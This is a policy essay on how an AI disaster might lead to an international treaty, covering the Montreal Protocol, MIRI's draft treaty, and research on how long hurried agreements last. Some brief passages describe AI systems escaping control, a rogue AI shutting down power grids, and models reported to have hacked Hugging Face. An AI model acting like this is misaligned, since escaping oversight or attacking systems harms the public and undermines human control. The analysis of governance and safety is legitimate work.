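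Both lists also leave out the dispute over who gets vaccines and on what terms, which is delaying the pandemic treaty in 2026. The two studies instead attribute much of the failure to the quarrel over whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory, which did damage cooperation early on. An AI treaty would raise a problem similar to the vaccine dispute if countries had to agree on who may use the most capable systems.

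The larger weakness is that both studies drew their conditions from the few cases those conditions are supposed to explain. Wilkinson and colleagues chose three crises because governments had responded to them in different ways. The Option Space chose well-documented cases often mentioned in debates about AI. With six cases and seven conditions, it is easy to find a list that fits. The newsletter acknowledges this, calling its conditions "a rough map of what might matter, not a predictive model".

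A fairer test would use other crises. The Option Space suggests several for future study, including the 1973 oil shock and the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia, and the lists fit both reasonably well. After Arab producers cut off oil supplies, sixteen importing countries agreed within about thirteen months to hold emergency stocks and share oil in a shortage. The cause was obvious, the harm was widespread, and the OECD gave them a forum. The cyberattacks hit only Estonia, and Russia denied responsibility. They led to a NATO research centre in Tallinn, but no treaty. Whoever scored these two cases also knew the outcomes, so the test is only slightly better than the original fit.

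### How AI accidents would score

The Option Space describes a hypothetical rogue AI system that shuts down power grids in several countries for a week. The cause might remain in dispute. Investigators would have to work out whether the model had acted on its own, a company had deployed it carelessly, or an attacker had directed it. The developer would hold much of the evidence and might not want to share it. If an attacker had used a downloadable model on private computers, the developer might have no records. The United States took seven months to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry, a much simpler program.

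Identifying the cause might not help either. If investigators traced the blackout to a Chinese model, Washington could conclude that Chinese AI is dangerous and that the United States must stay ahead. Beijing could respond that an American user had tampered with the model. A clear cause helps diplomacy when it reveals a danger that both governments face, as a reactor accident does, but it can hinder diplomacy when it implicates a rival.

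If the harm fell mainly on one country, other governments might leave the response to that country, as they did after Three Mile Island. An escaped AI system that damaged only American companies would look like a failure of American regulation, and Congress could act without consulting other governments.

Wilkinson and colleagues think that a financial or infrastructure crisis hitting all the major powers offers the best prospects for agreement. For example, faulty AI trading systems might freeze markets in New York, London and Shanghai on the same day. Regulators in those cities already know one another and could probably agree on new rules fairly quickly. But those rules would cover trading systems and would not necessarily limit the training of more powerful models, which is what most proposals for a binding AI treaty aim to do.

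### Whether a usable warning will come

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that any disaster will give a clear warning about superintelligence. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an essay on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could stop. A disaster that humanity survived would therefore almost certainly involve a much weaker system, and people could draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

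They also expect people to get used to warnings. In their account, an AI first tries to escape in a contrived laboratory test, rarely and incompetently, and observers find reasons to dismiss it. When a later model tries a little harder, people no longer see it as news. Their historical example is research that makes viruses more dangerous. Many experts considered a laboratory leak a possible cause of COVID-19, but governments did not agree to ban the riskiest experiments, and the subject became more partisan.

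The claim that no clear warning will come depends on a sharp jump from systems that people can easily stop to systems that nobody can stop. If capabilities grow more gradually, a fairly capable system could escape, do visible damage and still be shut down. The argument about misreading doesn't depend on such a jump, and the failed cases support it better. It also fits events so far in 2026. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, companies paused some of their training, but governments did not restrict training.

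Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a minor AI disaster could still lead to a ban on superintelligence if officials who already wanted a ban were ready to use the disaster. They compare this to how American officials used the attacks of September 2001 to justify overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq. They advise building support for a halt now instead of waiting for a warning.

A more hopeful reply is that the responses to several smaller shocks can build on one another. Three Mile Island produced no treaty, but it led the American nuclear industry to create an inspection body, INPO. That body became the model for the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which power companies founded in 1989 in response to Chernobyl. Its members review one another's plants and share performance data. The Option Space therefore recommends using each AI incident to test procedures and develop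 measures that governments could adopt after a larger one.

The SARS outbreak of 2003 led governments to strengthen the International Health Regulations two years later. The revised rules were legally binding and in force when COVID-19 arrived, but governments still responded separately and competed for vaccines.

Whether a series of small shocks eventually leads to an agreement depends on how each one changes the odds that the next will. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten incidents has a 10% chance of leading to an agreement. The chance that at least one does so is then 65%. If people become used to incidents and the chance halves each time, the total is only about 19%. If each incident leaves behind better procedures and more support, so that the chance rises by two percentage points each time, the total is 88%. Two people can therefore look at the same series of incidents and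 disagree about whether it makes a treaty likely, because they make different assumptions about how each incident affects the next.

INPO had been inspecting nuclear plants for about six years when Chernobyl exploded, so there was time to use the lessons of one accident in responding to the next. If Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder is right, there would be about a year and a half to learn from AI incidents in the same way.

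## What treaty texts and institutions prepared in advance can do

Governments that decide after a crisis that they want an agreement can save time by using existing work, and different kinds of preparation shorten different delays. For example, the experts who wrote the Chernobyl conventions in the summer of 1986 started from the IAEA's guidelines.

| Prepared in advance | Delay it shortens | Example |
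|---|---|---|
| Definitions and units | bargaining over what to limit | SALT I stalled over which weapons to count |
| Draft clauses | writing and legal review | IAEA guidelines, reused after Chernobyl |
| Named contacts | the first hours of a crisis | in 1962, Khrushchev's letter took twelve hours to reach Washington |
| Secretariat | calling meetings, setting up an inspectorate | the commission that prepared for the OPCW |
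| Tested inspection methods | bargaining over access, then equipping inspectors | Sandia's designs for monitoring missile factories |

Preparation doesn't make governments want an agreement, so it does little to shorten the wait until they do. It doesn't usually speed up ratification either, unless governments have agreed in advance on a quicker way to change the rules, as they did in the treaties that protect the ozone layer. Those treaties also provide a well-known example of a draft that lay ready for years.

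### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Governments adopted a research plan in 1977 and began negotiating a treaty in 1981, according to the *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016) from IISD, an institute that covers environmental negotiations. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, they agreed to monitor the ozone layer and share data, but not to reduce any gas.

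The convention was legally binding, but it served as a confidence-building measure. Governments had also tried to add a protocol limiting CFCs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban most uses of CFCs in spray cans, as several of them already had at home. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have cost its companies little. The two sides couldn't agree and decided to try again by 1987.

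Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring. Formal talks on a protocol opened in December 1986, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It took effect in January 1989 and required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after scientists hypothesized that CFCs deplete the ozone layer, but only nine months after formal talks opened. Negotiators already had a parent treaty that allowed for protocols, a UN body to host the talks, and years of argument over the rival proposals behind them. Scientists confirmed that CFCs caused the ozone hole only after the signing, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the hole played little direct part in the talks. The hole did alarm the public, but the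 protocol is a less clear example of an agreement driven by a crisis than the dates suggest.

The protocol also gave governments a fast way to tighten it. Adding a new gas requires an amendment, which members must ratify, but changing the schedule for a gas already on the list requires only an "adjustment", which takes effect automatically. In 1990, governments used adjustments to turn the 50% cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought that date forward to 1996.

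Finke points out that the comparison between ozone and AI is limited because ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, while AI development is fast and exponential, and suggests that a two-stage AI agreement could therefore include restrictions from the first stage. The Vienna Convention took about four years to negotiate and restricted nothing, while Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder is a year and a half away.

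### Seven years with a draft

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone, replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed phasing them down under the Montreal Protocol. Canada, Mexico and the United States followed that September with a proposal in legal text, which UNEP's *Draft decisions and proposed amendments to the Montreal Protocol* (2009) reproduces. The proposal lists the gases, sets out a schedule of cuts and specifies which words to change in each article. The drafters put the numbers they expected to negotiate in square brackets.

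For several years, opponents would not let a working group discuss the drafts. India, China and Argentina led the resistance in 2011, according to IISD (2011). The next year, IISD reported objections from India, China, Brazil and Cuba that HFCs were outside the protocol's scope. According to *HFCs, the Montreal Protocol and the UNFCCC* (2012), a briefing by the campaign group EIA, more than half of the members formally supported action, but in practice the meetings worked by consensus.

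In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed to work together on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). In 2015 the Montreal Protocol's 54 African members backed an amendment on HFCs, according to the environmental policy institute IGSD (2016). That November in Dubai, governments agreed to negotiate one during 2016. They adopted it in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016, and it took effect on 1 January 2019, according to the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2016). Governments spent about six and a half years waiting before the Dubai decision, eleven months negotiating and just over two years ratifying.

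The text published by UNEP keeps the 2009 draft's structure, but most of the dates changed.

| Provision | 2009 North American draft | 2016 Kigali Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the protocol | Article 2J and Annex F | the same |
| Unit of measurement | warming effect compared with carbon dioxide | the same |
| Number of schedules | two: developed and developing countries | four: two for each group |
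| First cut, developed countries | 2013 | 2019 for most |
| Final level, developed countries | 15% of baseline by 2033 | 15% by 2036 |
| Final level, developing countries | 15% of baseline by 2043 | 20% by 2045 or 15% by 2047 |

Wilkinson and colleagues use Kigali as an example of a ready draft that governments could adopt fairly quickly once the politics allowed. But IISD describes lawyers writing the final text while delegates were still bargaining over it. Delegates first read it through in the early hours of Saturday and adopted it at 6:54 a.m. One of the chairs joked that the next time members had discussed an amendment for seven years, he would give them at least a day to prepare the text. The old draft probably helped the lawyers finish overnight, because it showed where each clause belonged, but it did not make the decision come sooner.

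The protocol's institutions may have helped more. Its expert panel estimated the costs and benefits of four rival proposals. For developing countries, it estimated that India's proposal would cost the protocol's fund about 2.7 times as much as the North American one and prevent about a third as much warming pollution. Several governments disputed the panel's assumptions, but they had a common set of figures to argue about, which NATO and the Warsaw Pact never had in their fifteen years of talks about troops. The fund had existed since 1990, so negotiators could discuss how much aid poorer countries would receive without first creating a body to pay it.

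### The AI drafts

The most complete draft treaty on AI is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which researchers at MIRI published in November 2025. It measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. Companies could freely train models with up to 10^22 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, they would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Anything larger would be illegal, as would using more than 10^23 operations to further train an existing model. These limits are strict enough that they would have banned the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations.

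A second rule would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Governments would have 120 days to gather these larger clusters into declared sites and submit a register of them.

The two rules work together. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second, so

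time to reach the banned size = 10^24 / (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds,

or two years. Someone who stayed just under the chip limit would need that long for one banned training run.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits and spells out the rules on chips and research. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Governments would restrict research on better training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways to train models on ordinary computers. An international agency would decide which research to ban and which only to monitor.

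The two drafts come from people at the same institute, but they differ on who would be in charge. The book's version puts a council of 15 countries in charge, deciding most matters by majority vote. The November text starts with a council of two, the United States and China, each with a veto. A government that turned to either draft in a crisis would still have to settle the main political question of who is in charge.

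In 2024 TIME published an earlier and much looser proposal from the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit. Under its "Conditional AI Safety Treaty", countries would keep developing AI for now but promise to halt unsafe training once national AI safety institutes judged that AI was too close to escaping human control. Governments would have to do less today, so the treaty might be easier to sign. But the proposal contains no treaty text, and it leaves the hardest definition, what counts as "too close", to institutes that, like the American one, may have no power to stop anyone.

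### What a government could adopt overnight

For most of these provisions, a government acting alone could put one part into effect at home within days, if its laws allowed, but another part depends on something nobody has finished.

| Provision | Possible within days | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | order owners to declare large clusters | a precise definition of an AI chip, staff to check |
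| Notice of training runs | order companies to report them | an international office to receive reports |
| Ban on large runs | announce a ban at home | inspectors who can show others that it is working |
| Checks on chip use | switch off sites that nobody can check | detailed monitoring procedures |
| Research limits | stop funding some work | a clear line between banned and permitted research |
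| Conditional halt | endorse the principle | a test for the danger point, a treaty text |

The reporting rules are the most usable. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. He used an existing law and gave officials 90 days to set up the requirement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a government can also quickly revoke a rule adopted this way.

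The larger provisions are much less ready. Both drafts leave important details to unwritten annexes. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge on their website that they are not policymakers or experts in international law. Both drafts also anticipate that governments would divide their contents among several agreements.

The November text also describes a hypothetical path to adoption. Washington and Beijing would first issue joint declarations, then exchange confidential information about powerful systems and announce large training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits in the third stage and apply them in the fourth. This is the same sequence as in the Cold War, and the text gives no dates for it. Having a draft would shorten the third stage, but the first two could still use up the available time.

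### Three requirements

Wilkinson and colleagues set out three requirements for an off-the-shelf text, meaning a treaty or clause drafted in advance for quick adoption:

- **A fixed core.** States already agree on the scope, the main obligations, the wording, and in general terms how to handle compliance.
- **Adjustable modules.** Governments can choose the parts that suit the crisis and change details later.
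- **Existing enforcement.** Established bodies are ready to apply the rules, alone or alongside new ones.

The HFC amendment met the second and third requirements well before 2016, because the Montreal Protocol already had an adjustment procedure, a fund and a compliance committee. The first requirement, a core that states agreed on, took seven years. The AI drafts partly meet the second requirement, since their thresholds can change and governments could use some articles separately, but they don't meet the first or third.

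The first requirement is also close to circular, because governments that have agreed on the main obligations have already done most of the negotiating. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that states could discuss a text in calm periods without committing to adopt it, and leave enforcement and cost-sharing for later. That would make talks easier to start, but disputes over money and deadlines were among the main obstacles at Kigali, and postponing such disputes leaves them for the crisis.

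One suggestion is to use existing institutions. The Financial Stability Board, for example, could extend its crisis procedures to financial shocks caused by AI without waiting for a treaty. These procedures would help contain an accident, but they would not limit the training of new models.

### When governments change their minds

Leicht objects to slow negotiations because compromises lose their value when governments change their minds about AI. The same objection applies to texts prepared in advance. It is difficult to prepare for such changes because nobody knows which concern will come next. Security officials might spend two years on a text about weapons and then find that mass unemployment has become the urgent problem.

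The EU AI Act, Leicht's example, only partly supports this. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, before ChatGPT. Perceptions then shifted, and the law nearly failed in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Negotiators reached a deal that December. They added rules for general-purpose models but kept most of the original framework, including bans on some uses and stricter requirements for risky ones, so the earlier drafting was still useful.

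The HFC drafts support the same conclusion. Their structure and unit of measurement stayed the same over seven years, but the dates and the grouping of countries changed. A sensible AI draft would therefore settle how to count chips and training runs and leave the limits in brackets.

AI drafts also become outdated for a technical reason. The November text cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. After *t* years,

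computing needed = original amount / 3^*t*.

The computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a hundredth after about 4.2 years. A run of 10^22 operations, small enough to need no approval, could then produce what took 10^24 when the draft was new. The proposed research limits are meant to slow this decline, but they have no effect until the draft is adopted. The draft lets the head of its technical body tighten the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and either Washington or Beijing could block approval.

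Leicht recommends preparing many short proposals for different emergencies instead of one comprehensive treaty. For example, one might cover the theft of a dangerous model and another an AI-assisted disease outbreak. Each should use the language of the ministry likely to handle it, and remain useful if governments adopt only part of it or enforce it differently. This is a good answer to changing perceptions, because a government newly worried about one danger could adopt the relevant text without accepting a whole theory of AI.

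A menu of separate measures works less well for limits on training, because the measures depend on one another. A chip register is useful alone, but a training cap needs a register so that inspectors know where to look, and without limits on research the cap becomes less effective every year. Governments choosing from a menu would probably take the least demanding measures first, as they did after Chernobyl, when they adopted rules on warning other countries of accidents but left out reactor safety.

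### Whether governments use outsiders' texts

Canada, Mexico and the United States wrote the 2009 draft HFC amendment and could put it on the agenda themselves. MIRI cannot do that, so the Kigali Amendment is weak evidence about the prospects of a treaty text written by outsiders.

Some such texts have become law. In 1934 the International Committee of the Red Cross, a private Swiss organisation, presented a draft convention to protect civilians in enemy hands. Governments planned to consider it at a conference in 1940, but the Second World War prevented the meeting. The committee prepared new drafts after the war, and governments used them to complete the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 in under four months of final negotiations. But the Red Cross had unusual advantages, because governments attended its conferences and had been adopting treaties based on its work since 1864.

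A less encouraging case is the model treaty to abolish nuclear weapons that a group of lawyers, scientists and doctors published in 1997. Costa Rica circulated it at the United Nations. Twenty years later, governments adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but it was much shorter and left most of the rules for verifying disarmament to be decided afterward.

The easiest way to check whether an official AI agreement drew on a prepared draft would be to look for the draft's distinctive details. If the agreement set a limit of 16 H100s and a deadline of 120 days, its drafters had probably used MIRI's text, whereas a general promise to keep humans in control could have come from many other sources. Negotiating records would be stronger evidence, especially if a government had submitted the draft under its own name. To learn whether the draft also saved time, researchers would need to compare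 the talks with similar ones that started without a text, and to count the drafts that nobody used.

Governments and researchers could test draft treaty clauses before any crisis. They could give officials from several countries an invented AI emergency, the draft clauses and two days to reach an agreement, then see which clauses the officials kept.

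## Whether agreements made in haste hold up

An agreement can fail because its text omits something important, or because a party breaks it or withdraws early. Haste most plausibly causes omissions. For example, experts wrote the Chernobyl conventions in one summer and never defined which accidents were serious enough to report. But slow negotiations leave gaps too. The 1963 test ban took eight years to negotiate and still did not cover underground tests. Cheating and withdrawal depend more on what governments want after they sign than on how quickly they negotiated.

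A gap in an agreement can cause trouble quickly, as a recent ceasefire shows. On 8 April 2026 the United States and Iran agreed to stop fighting, and Pakistan's prime minister, who had mediated, announced that the truce covered Lebanon. Within hours, Israel said the truce did not cover Lebanon and attacked there, according to *how do wars end*, a 2026 review of research on war endings. Iran reportedly responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz.

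### Evidence from the ends of wars

Most statistical research on whether hurried agreements last is about wars, partly because it is easy to tell when a peace has failed. The review covers 72 cases in which fighting between states ended from 1946 to 2023. Diplomacy ended the fighting in 33 cases, and fighting resumed within ten years in 15% of them (about 5). Military means ended it in the other 39, and fighting resumed within ten years in 33% of those (about 13). With so few failures, chance could explain part of the difference.

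Researchers have rarely measured how long negotiators spent on a text, but they have studied outside pressure, which often makes negotiators hurry. In *Making and Keeping Peace*, Werner and Yuen (2005) argue that a ceasefire lasts when neither side expects to get better terms by fighting again. Outsiders who stop a war early may leave one side believing it could still win. Werner and Yuen found that ceasefires produced by such pressure were significantly more likely to fail, and that those that followed consistent battlefield results were more likely to last.

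They also argue that getting the terms right can matter more than adding monitoring or penalties. In *Ensuring Peace*, Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008) found that the strength of the agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted in their data on ceasefires between states from 1914 to 2001. Other research cited in the review found that buffer zones and similar provisions do help, so the value of careful drafting is in dispute.

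*Agreement without peace* (Beardsley, 2008) tested how mediators affected international crises from 1918 to 2001. Mediators made agreements more likely in the short run but less durable in the long run. The explanation is that a mediator's threats and rewards give the parties a reason to sign that weakens as the mediator loses influence or interest.

*Sticks and carrots for peace* (Ruhe and Volg, 2021) re-examined the published evidence and reached a different conclusion. It found that crises in which a mediator used threats or rewards were followed by more stability than crises without a mediator, although the advantage faded and became statistically insignificant after several years. Beardsley's reply, *Clarifying the mediation dilemma*, accepts that Ruhe and Volg's method makes the trade-off clearer but disputes their conclusions.

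Part of this dispute is about how to measure durability. One measure is the *hazard rate*, the chance that an agreement still in force will break down in the next year. Another is the *survival rate*, the share of agreements still in force. Suppose that 2% of pressured agreements fail in each of the first five years and 8% in each year after that, while 5% of the others fail every year.

| Years after signing | Pressured agreements still in force | Other agreements still in force |
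|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 77% |
| 9 | 65% | 63% |
| 10 | 60% | 60% |

From the sixth year, the pressured agreements fail faster, but they don't lose their lead until the tenth. The rising hazard should worry someone who wants permanent peace, though the early survival rate matters more to someone who needs a pause in AI training to last two years. If Ruhe and Volg are right, short timelines make the long-run weakness of pressured agreements less important.

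The kind of pressure also matters. *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina 2019) compared similar ceasefires from 1914 to 2001 that were reached with and without third-party pressure. Diplomatic pressure was associated with breakdown, economic pressure had no effect in the long run, and military pressure was associated with longer peace. Pechenkina's explanation is that pressure that takes little effort can get a signature without doing much to deter another war. This is a bad sign for AI agreements, because other countries could put diplomatic pressure on Washington and Beijing but could hardly threaten them with force.

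### Deadlines

*Time to Agree* (Pinfari, 2010), the study closest to the question of haste, covers 68 negotiations in territorial conflicts between 1990 and 2005. Pinfari scored each negotiation from 0 to 1 on features such as time pressure, the number of issues and how long any agreement lasted, then looked for combinations of features that regularly accompanied durable agreements. High time pressure accompanied both broad and limited agreements. Durable agreements tended to come from talks with little or no time pressure.

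The pattern was clearest when the issues were complicated. Among conflicts in which both sides were stuck in a costly stalemate, the combination of no time pressure, many issues and small cultural differences had the maximum consistency score of 1.0. This means that in every case, the agreement's durability rating was at least as high as the rating for how well the case fitted the combination. But the combination accounted for only 29% of the durability Pinfari was trying to explain.

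Time pressure was also the weakest factor in this part of the study, and the simplest version of the model did not include it. In a subset of 20 intense conflicts with strong outside involvement, durable agreements occurred with some combinations of factors that included deadlines.

Pinfari also compared the Dayton talks of 1995, which ended the war in Bosnia, with the failed Israeli–Palestinian summit at Camp David in 2000. Negotiators at both worked under extreme time pressure in the final days. Pinfari concludes that pressure works in such talks only when mediators apply it to a specific deadlock. By that standard, negotiators at an emergency AI summit could reasonably choose the numbers in an otherwise finished draft, but would be poorly placed to design an inspection system.

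These findings carry over to technology treaties only in part. An AI disaster could have the same effect as a forceful mediator, giving governments a reason to sign that weakens as their fear fades. But a secret training run may be harder to detect than a resumed war. Mediators also tend to take on the hardest conflicts, which can make their agreements look worse than they are.

The 1993 Arusha Accords in Rwanda show the risk of relying on promises of later help. Outside governments pressed the parties to sign and promised a peacekeeping force. According to Beardsley (2013), in *Using the Right Tool for the Job*, the force was weaker than expected and slow to arrive, which gave extremist militias left out of the peace process an opening before the 1994 genocide. An AI agreement that depended on inspectors would have the same weakness if they arrived a year late.

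### The Syrian chemical weapons deal

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The American government estimated that they killed more than 1,400 people, though other estimates are lower. President Obama asked Congress to approve air strikes. On 9 September his secretary of state, John Kerry, remarked that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could avoid an attack by handing over all his chemical weapons within a week. Russia, Assad's ally, took up the idea the same day. Kerry and the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, met in Geneva on 12 September and on 14 September, 24 days after the attack, announced a framework for eliminating the weapons.

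They could move this fast because they didn't have to write a treaty. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments had finished two decades earlier, and the OPCW already had inspectors. The framework gave Syria a week to list its weapons and set mid-2014 as the deadline for eliminating them. On 27 September the OPCW's executive council approved a detailed schedule, and the UN Security Council made it binding. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October.

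Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It missed several interim deadlines, but the last declared chemicals left the country on 23 June 2014, just over nine months after the framework. By August, a specially equipped American ship had neutralised the most dangerous of them.

Chlorine attacks began before the removal of Syria's declared chemical weapons was complete. Chlorine has many ordinary uses, so Syria did not have to declare it, although the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids using it as a weapon. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW later blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks, and for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 that killed more than 80 people. The OPCW's experts found gaps and contradictions in Syria's declaration, and Syria amended it repeatedly without resolving most of them. In November 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators'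 mandate. The OPCW's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

Inspectors made their largest finds only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 an OPCW team found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, and extensive documents, according to *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (Global Issues, 2026). The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). By September the new authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026).

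Syria's obligations were clear, and haste probably explains little of its failure to keep them. A government with one week to list its weapons will make mistakes, but Assad's government kept rockets hidden for more than a decade. A longer negotiation would have given it more time to hide them.

The deal was still worth making quickly. It removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from Syria during a civil war in which the Islamic State group seized large parts of the country in 2014. Partial compliance might achieve less in an AI agreement. Removing most of a chemical arsenal reduces the number of people it can kill, but a hidden cluster of chips could be enough for the one training run that the agreement was meant to prevent.

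### The Iran nuclear deal

Iran's nuclear deal took much longer to negotiate and was more detailed. Iran and six powers reached an interim agreement in November 2013 and the final one almost twenty months later, on 14 July 2015, after more than a decade of on-and-off diplomacy. The text and its annexes ran to about 160 pages and limited how many centrifuges Iran could operate, how far it could enrich uranium and how much enriched uranium it could keep. American officials estimated that under these limits Iran would need at least a year to produce enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months.

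The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018, less than three years after it was reached. Iran began to exceed the limits in mid-2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. In June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

The deal was drafted in detail, but majorities in both houses of Congress opposed it. President Obama treated it as a political commitment and did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty, so the next president could withdraw without anyone's approval. The negotiators included a clause that let any one participant bring back UN sanctions on Iran without facing a veto, but no comparable penalty for an American withdrawal.

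Leicht considers the deal the most useful model for AI diplomacy because it addressed one narrow danger and had broad support, including from Russia and China. As an example of crisis diplomacy gone wrong, Leicht cites the Treaty of Versailles, where leaders who wanted to punish Germany ignored their experts. But the Paris conference had more than five months to write that treaty, so lack of time was not the main problem.

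Other arms agreements also show no simple link between negotiating time and durability.

| Agreement | Length of final talks | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Syrian framework, 2013 | 3 days | declared stockpile removed, other weapons hidden and used |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 3 months | expired at the end of 1936 after Japan gave notice |
| Iran deal, 2015 | 20 months | United States left after less than 3 years |
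| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 2.5 years | United States left after 30 years |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 6 years | United States left after almost 32 years |

Five chosen cases can't establish a rule, but in all three American withdrawals, the president who withdrew was not the one who had made the agreement. In the INF case, the United States also had strong grounds to accuse Russia of cheating. A government negotiating with the United States has to consider who might win the next election, and extra months of drafting do not remove the risk that a new president will withdraw.

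### Clauses for changing or ending an agreement

Governments that sign in a hurry can plan to correct the text later. A review clause obliges them to meet on a set date, and an amendment procedure sets out how they can change it. A sunset clause ends the agreement on a fixed date unless they renew it. A withdrawal clause lets one party leave, usually after giving notice.

Each of these has a drawback. The main limits on Iran's nuclear program were to expire after ten to fifteen years, which helped to win Iran's consent but gave American opponents of the deal one of their best arguments. Withdrawal clauses reassure governments that they won't be trapped, but also make leaving more acceptable. Without one, under the general law of treaties, a party can usually leave only if all the others consent, or if the parties intended or implied a right to withdraw.

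In a July 2026 paper, Finke asks when governments should loosen a limit on the computing power used to train AI. None of the nine earlier treaties in the paper sets conditions for ending once its purpose is achieved. Most only provide a way for a dissatisfied party to leave. Finke thinks governments will want to know in advance how limits on AI could end, since they would be giving up large economic benefits.

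The paper scores seven possible arrangements on four criteria. A condition is accurate if it reflects whether AI development has become safe enough, and verifiable if everyone can tell when it has been met. The other two criteria are how much freedom it leaves to governments and how well similar clauses have worked before.

| Condition for loosening the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
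|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | medium | high | low | medium |
| Fixed time limit | low | high | medium | high |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | low | low | high | medium |
| No AI-related incidents | medium | high | medium | low |
| A joint global AI project exists | medium | high | low | low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | high | medium | medium | low |
| Conditions to be set later | – | – | high | medium |

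The scores are one researcher's judgement, and some look generous. Finke rates the absence of incidents as medium in accuracy, but admits that a period without incidents with weaker AI may reveal little about the safety of stronger AI. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose.

Only safety progress is rated high for accuracy, and it is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers. None of them found a method that worked on all ten questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limits after the paid testers failed would have done so too early.

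Finke proposes applying the limits immediately and settling the conditions later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social disruption. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. The notice period is meant to let members stay ahead if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up.

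A temporary agreement to limit AI training would suit a crisis, because governments could sign it before they agreed on what makes AI safe. But a government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the agreement to expire. Making the limits continue by default would prevent this, but governments might then refuse to sign for fear of never getting out.

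A fixed end date also encourages preparation for a race. In Gan's model of a pause, computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, computing power would be about a thousand times greater when the limits ended after five years. Such growth would be hard to sustain, particularly if companies could not train larger models, but even a small part of it would make a sudden restart dangerous. Raising the cap in steps would be safer than removing it all at once.

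### Limits that go out of date

A hurried AI agreement would probably limit computing power because inspectors can measure it. But Finke notes that better algorithms and training data would keep AI improving under a cap. MIRI's draft treaty uses an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year.

That estimate shows how often governments would need to revise the cap. If they will tolerate a rise by a factor of *k* in what the cap effectively permits, then

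time between revisions = ln *k* / ln 3 years.

They would have to revise the cap every seven and a half months to keep the rise below a doubling. A yearly review would allow a tripling between meetings, and a review every five years, as is common in arms control, would be nearly useless.

Governments could instead write the decline into the agreement, so that the cap falls to a third of its previous level each year unless they vote to stop it. A party that wanted looser limits would then have to persuade the others. This is risky because nobody knows the future rate of decline. If restrictions on research slowed progress so that the computing needed fell only by half each year, the cap would be almost eight times stricter after five years than governments intended.

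The European Union's AI Act is more flexible. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can change that figure without a new law. The United States and China would be much less willing to give such power to an international body.

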